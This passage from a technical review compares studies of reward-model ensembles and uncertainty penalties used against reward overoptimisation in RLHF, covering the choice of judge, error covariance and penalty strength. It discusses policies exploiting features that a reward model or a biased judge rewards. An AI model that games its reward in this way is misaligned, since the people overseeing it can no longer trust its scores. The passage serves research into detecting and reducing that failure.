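| Eisenstein and colleagues | 220 million to 3 billion | Yes | Yes | A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and a prompted language model |
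| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | No | No | GPT-4, with people deciding unclear cases |

The choice of judge can hide overoptimisation, because a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward model can give high scores to the features that the policy has learned to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated some evaluations with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons. The ensembles' policies also did better in these evaluations, but there were more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse. A separate judge, such as the Eurus-RM-7B model that scored Liu, Lu and Sun's best-of-N selections, reduces this risk, but it can still share a bias with the reward model, such as a bias towards long answers.

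A noisy independent judge causes the opposite problem. If we measure each ensemble member's error against one judge's score, the judge's own mistakes enter every measured error and look like an error the members share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two judges whose mistakes are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. Taking the covariance between errors measured against one judge and errors measured against the other then removes this effect on average. They recommend judges that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a language model.

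In experiments that tested averaging the ensemble members' rewards, it accounted for most of the gain in best-of-N selection. The evidence that the penalty adds a further benefit is strongest for PPO with small reward models and randomly corrupted labels. Random label errors can affect each member differently, and Coste and colleagues found that maximising the mean reward in this setting sharply increased disagreement among members. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels and larger reward models, found no consistent benefit from the penalty. They note that their results are more negative than those of Coste and colleagues, who used artificial labels and ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

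One defence of pessimism is that Eisenstein and colleagues tested only one penalty strength, one standard deviation, estimated from five ensemble members. Hahami and colleagues add that the pessimistic rules should all approach the mean when the KL penalty is strong, so small differences are expected there. This fits the large benefit Coste and colleagues saw in PPO with weak KL penalties. But it does not explain why, with 220-million-parameter reward models for chatbot answers and the weakest KL penalty tested, the pretraining ensemble's mean scored 1.22 and the penalised version only 0.64.

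The theory also does not yet determine how strong the penalty should be. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, Hahami and colleagues' formula would multiply the ensemble's variance by 50, while Coste and colleagues used a multiplier of 0.1 in the PPO runs where they tracked disagreement. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning the multiplier may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. If so, a successful penalty is evidence that the training setting is useful, but not that the interval behind it is accurate.

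None of these policy experiments used a reward model with more than 7 billion parameters. Larger models may have smaller individual errors, leaving less for a penalty to correct, but their shared errors could still mislead a policy. A direct test of the penalty would be to train policies on one ensemble with several penalty strengths, including zero, and several KL coefficients for each, then have people who did not label the training data compare the policies' responses.
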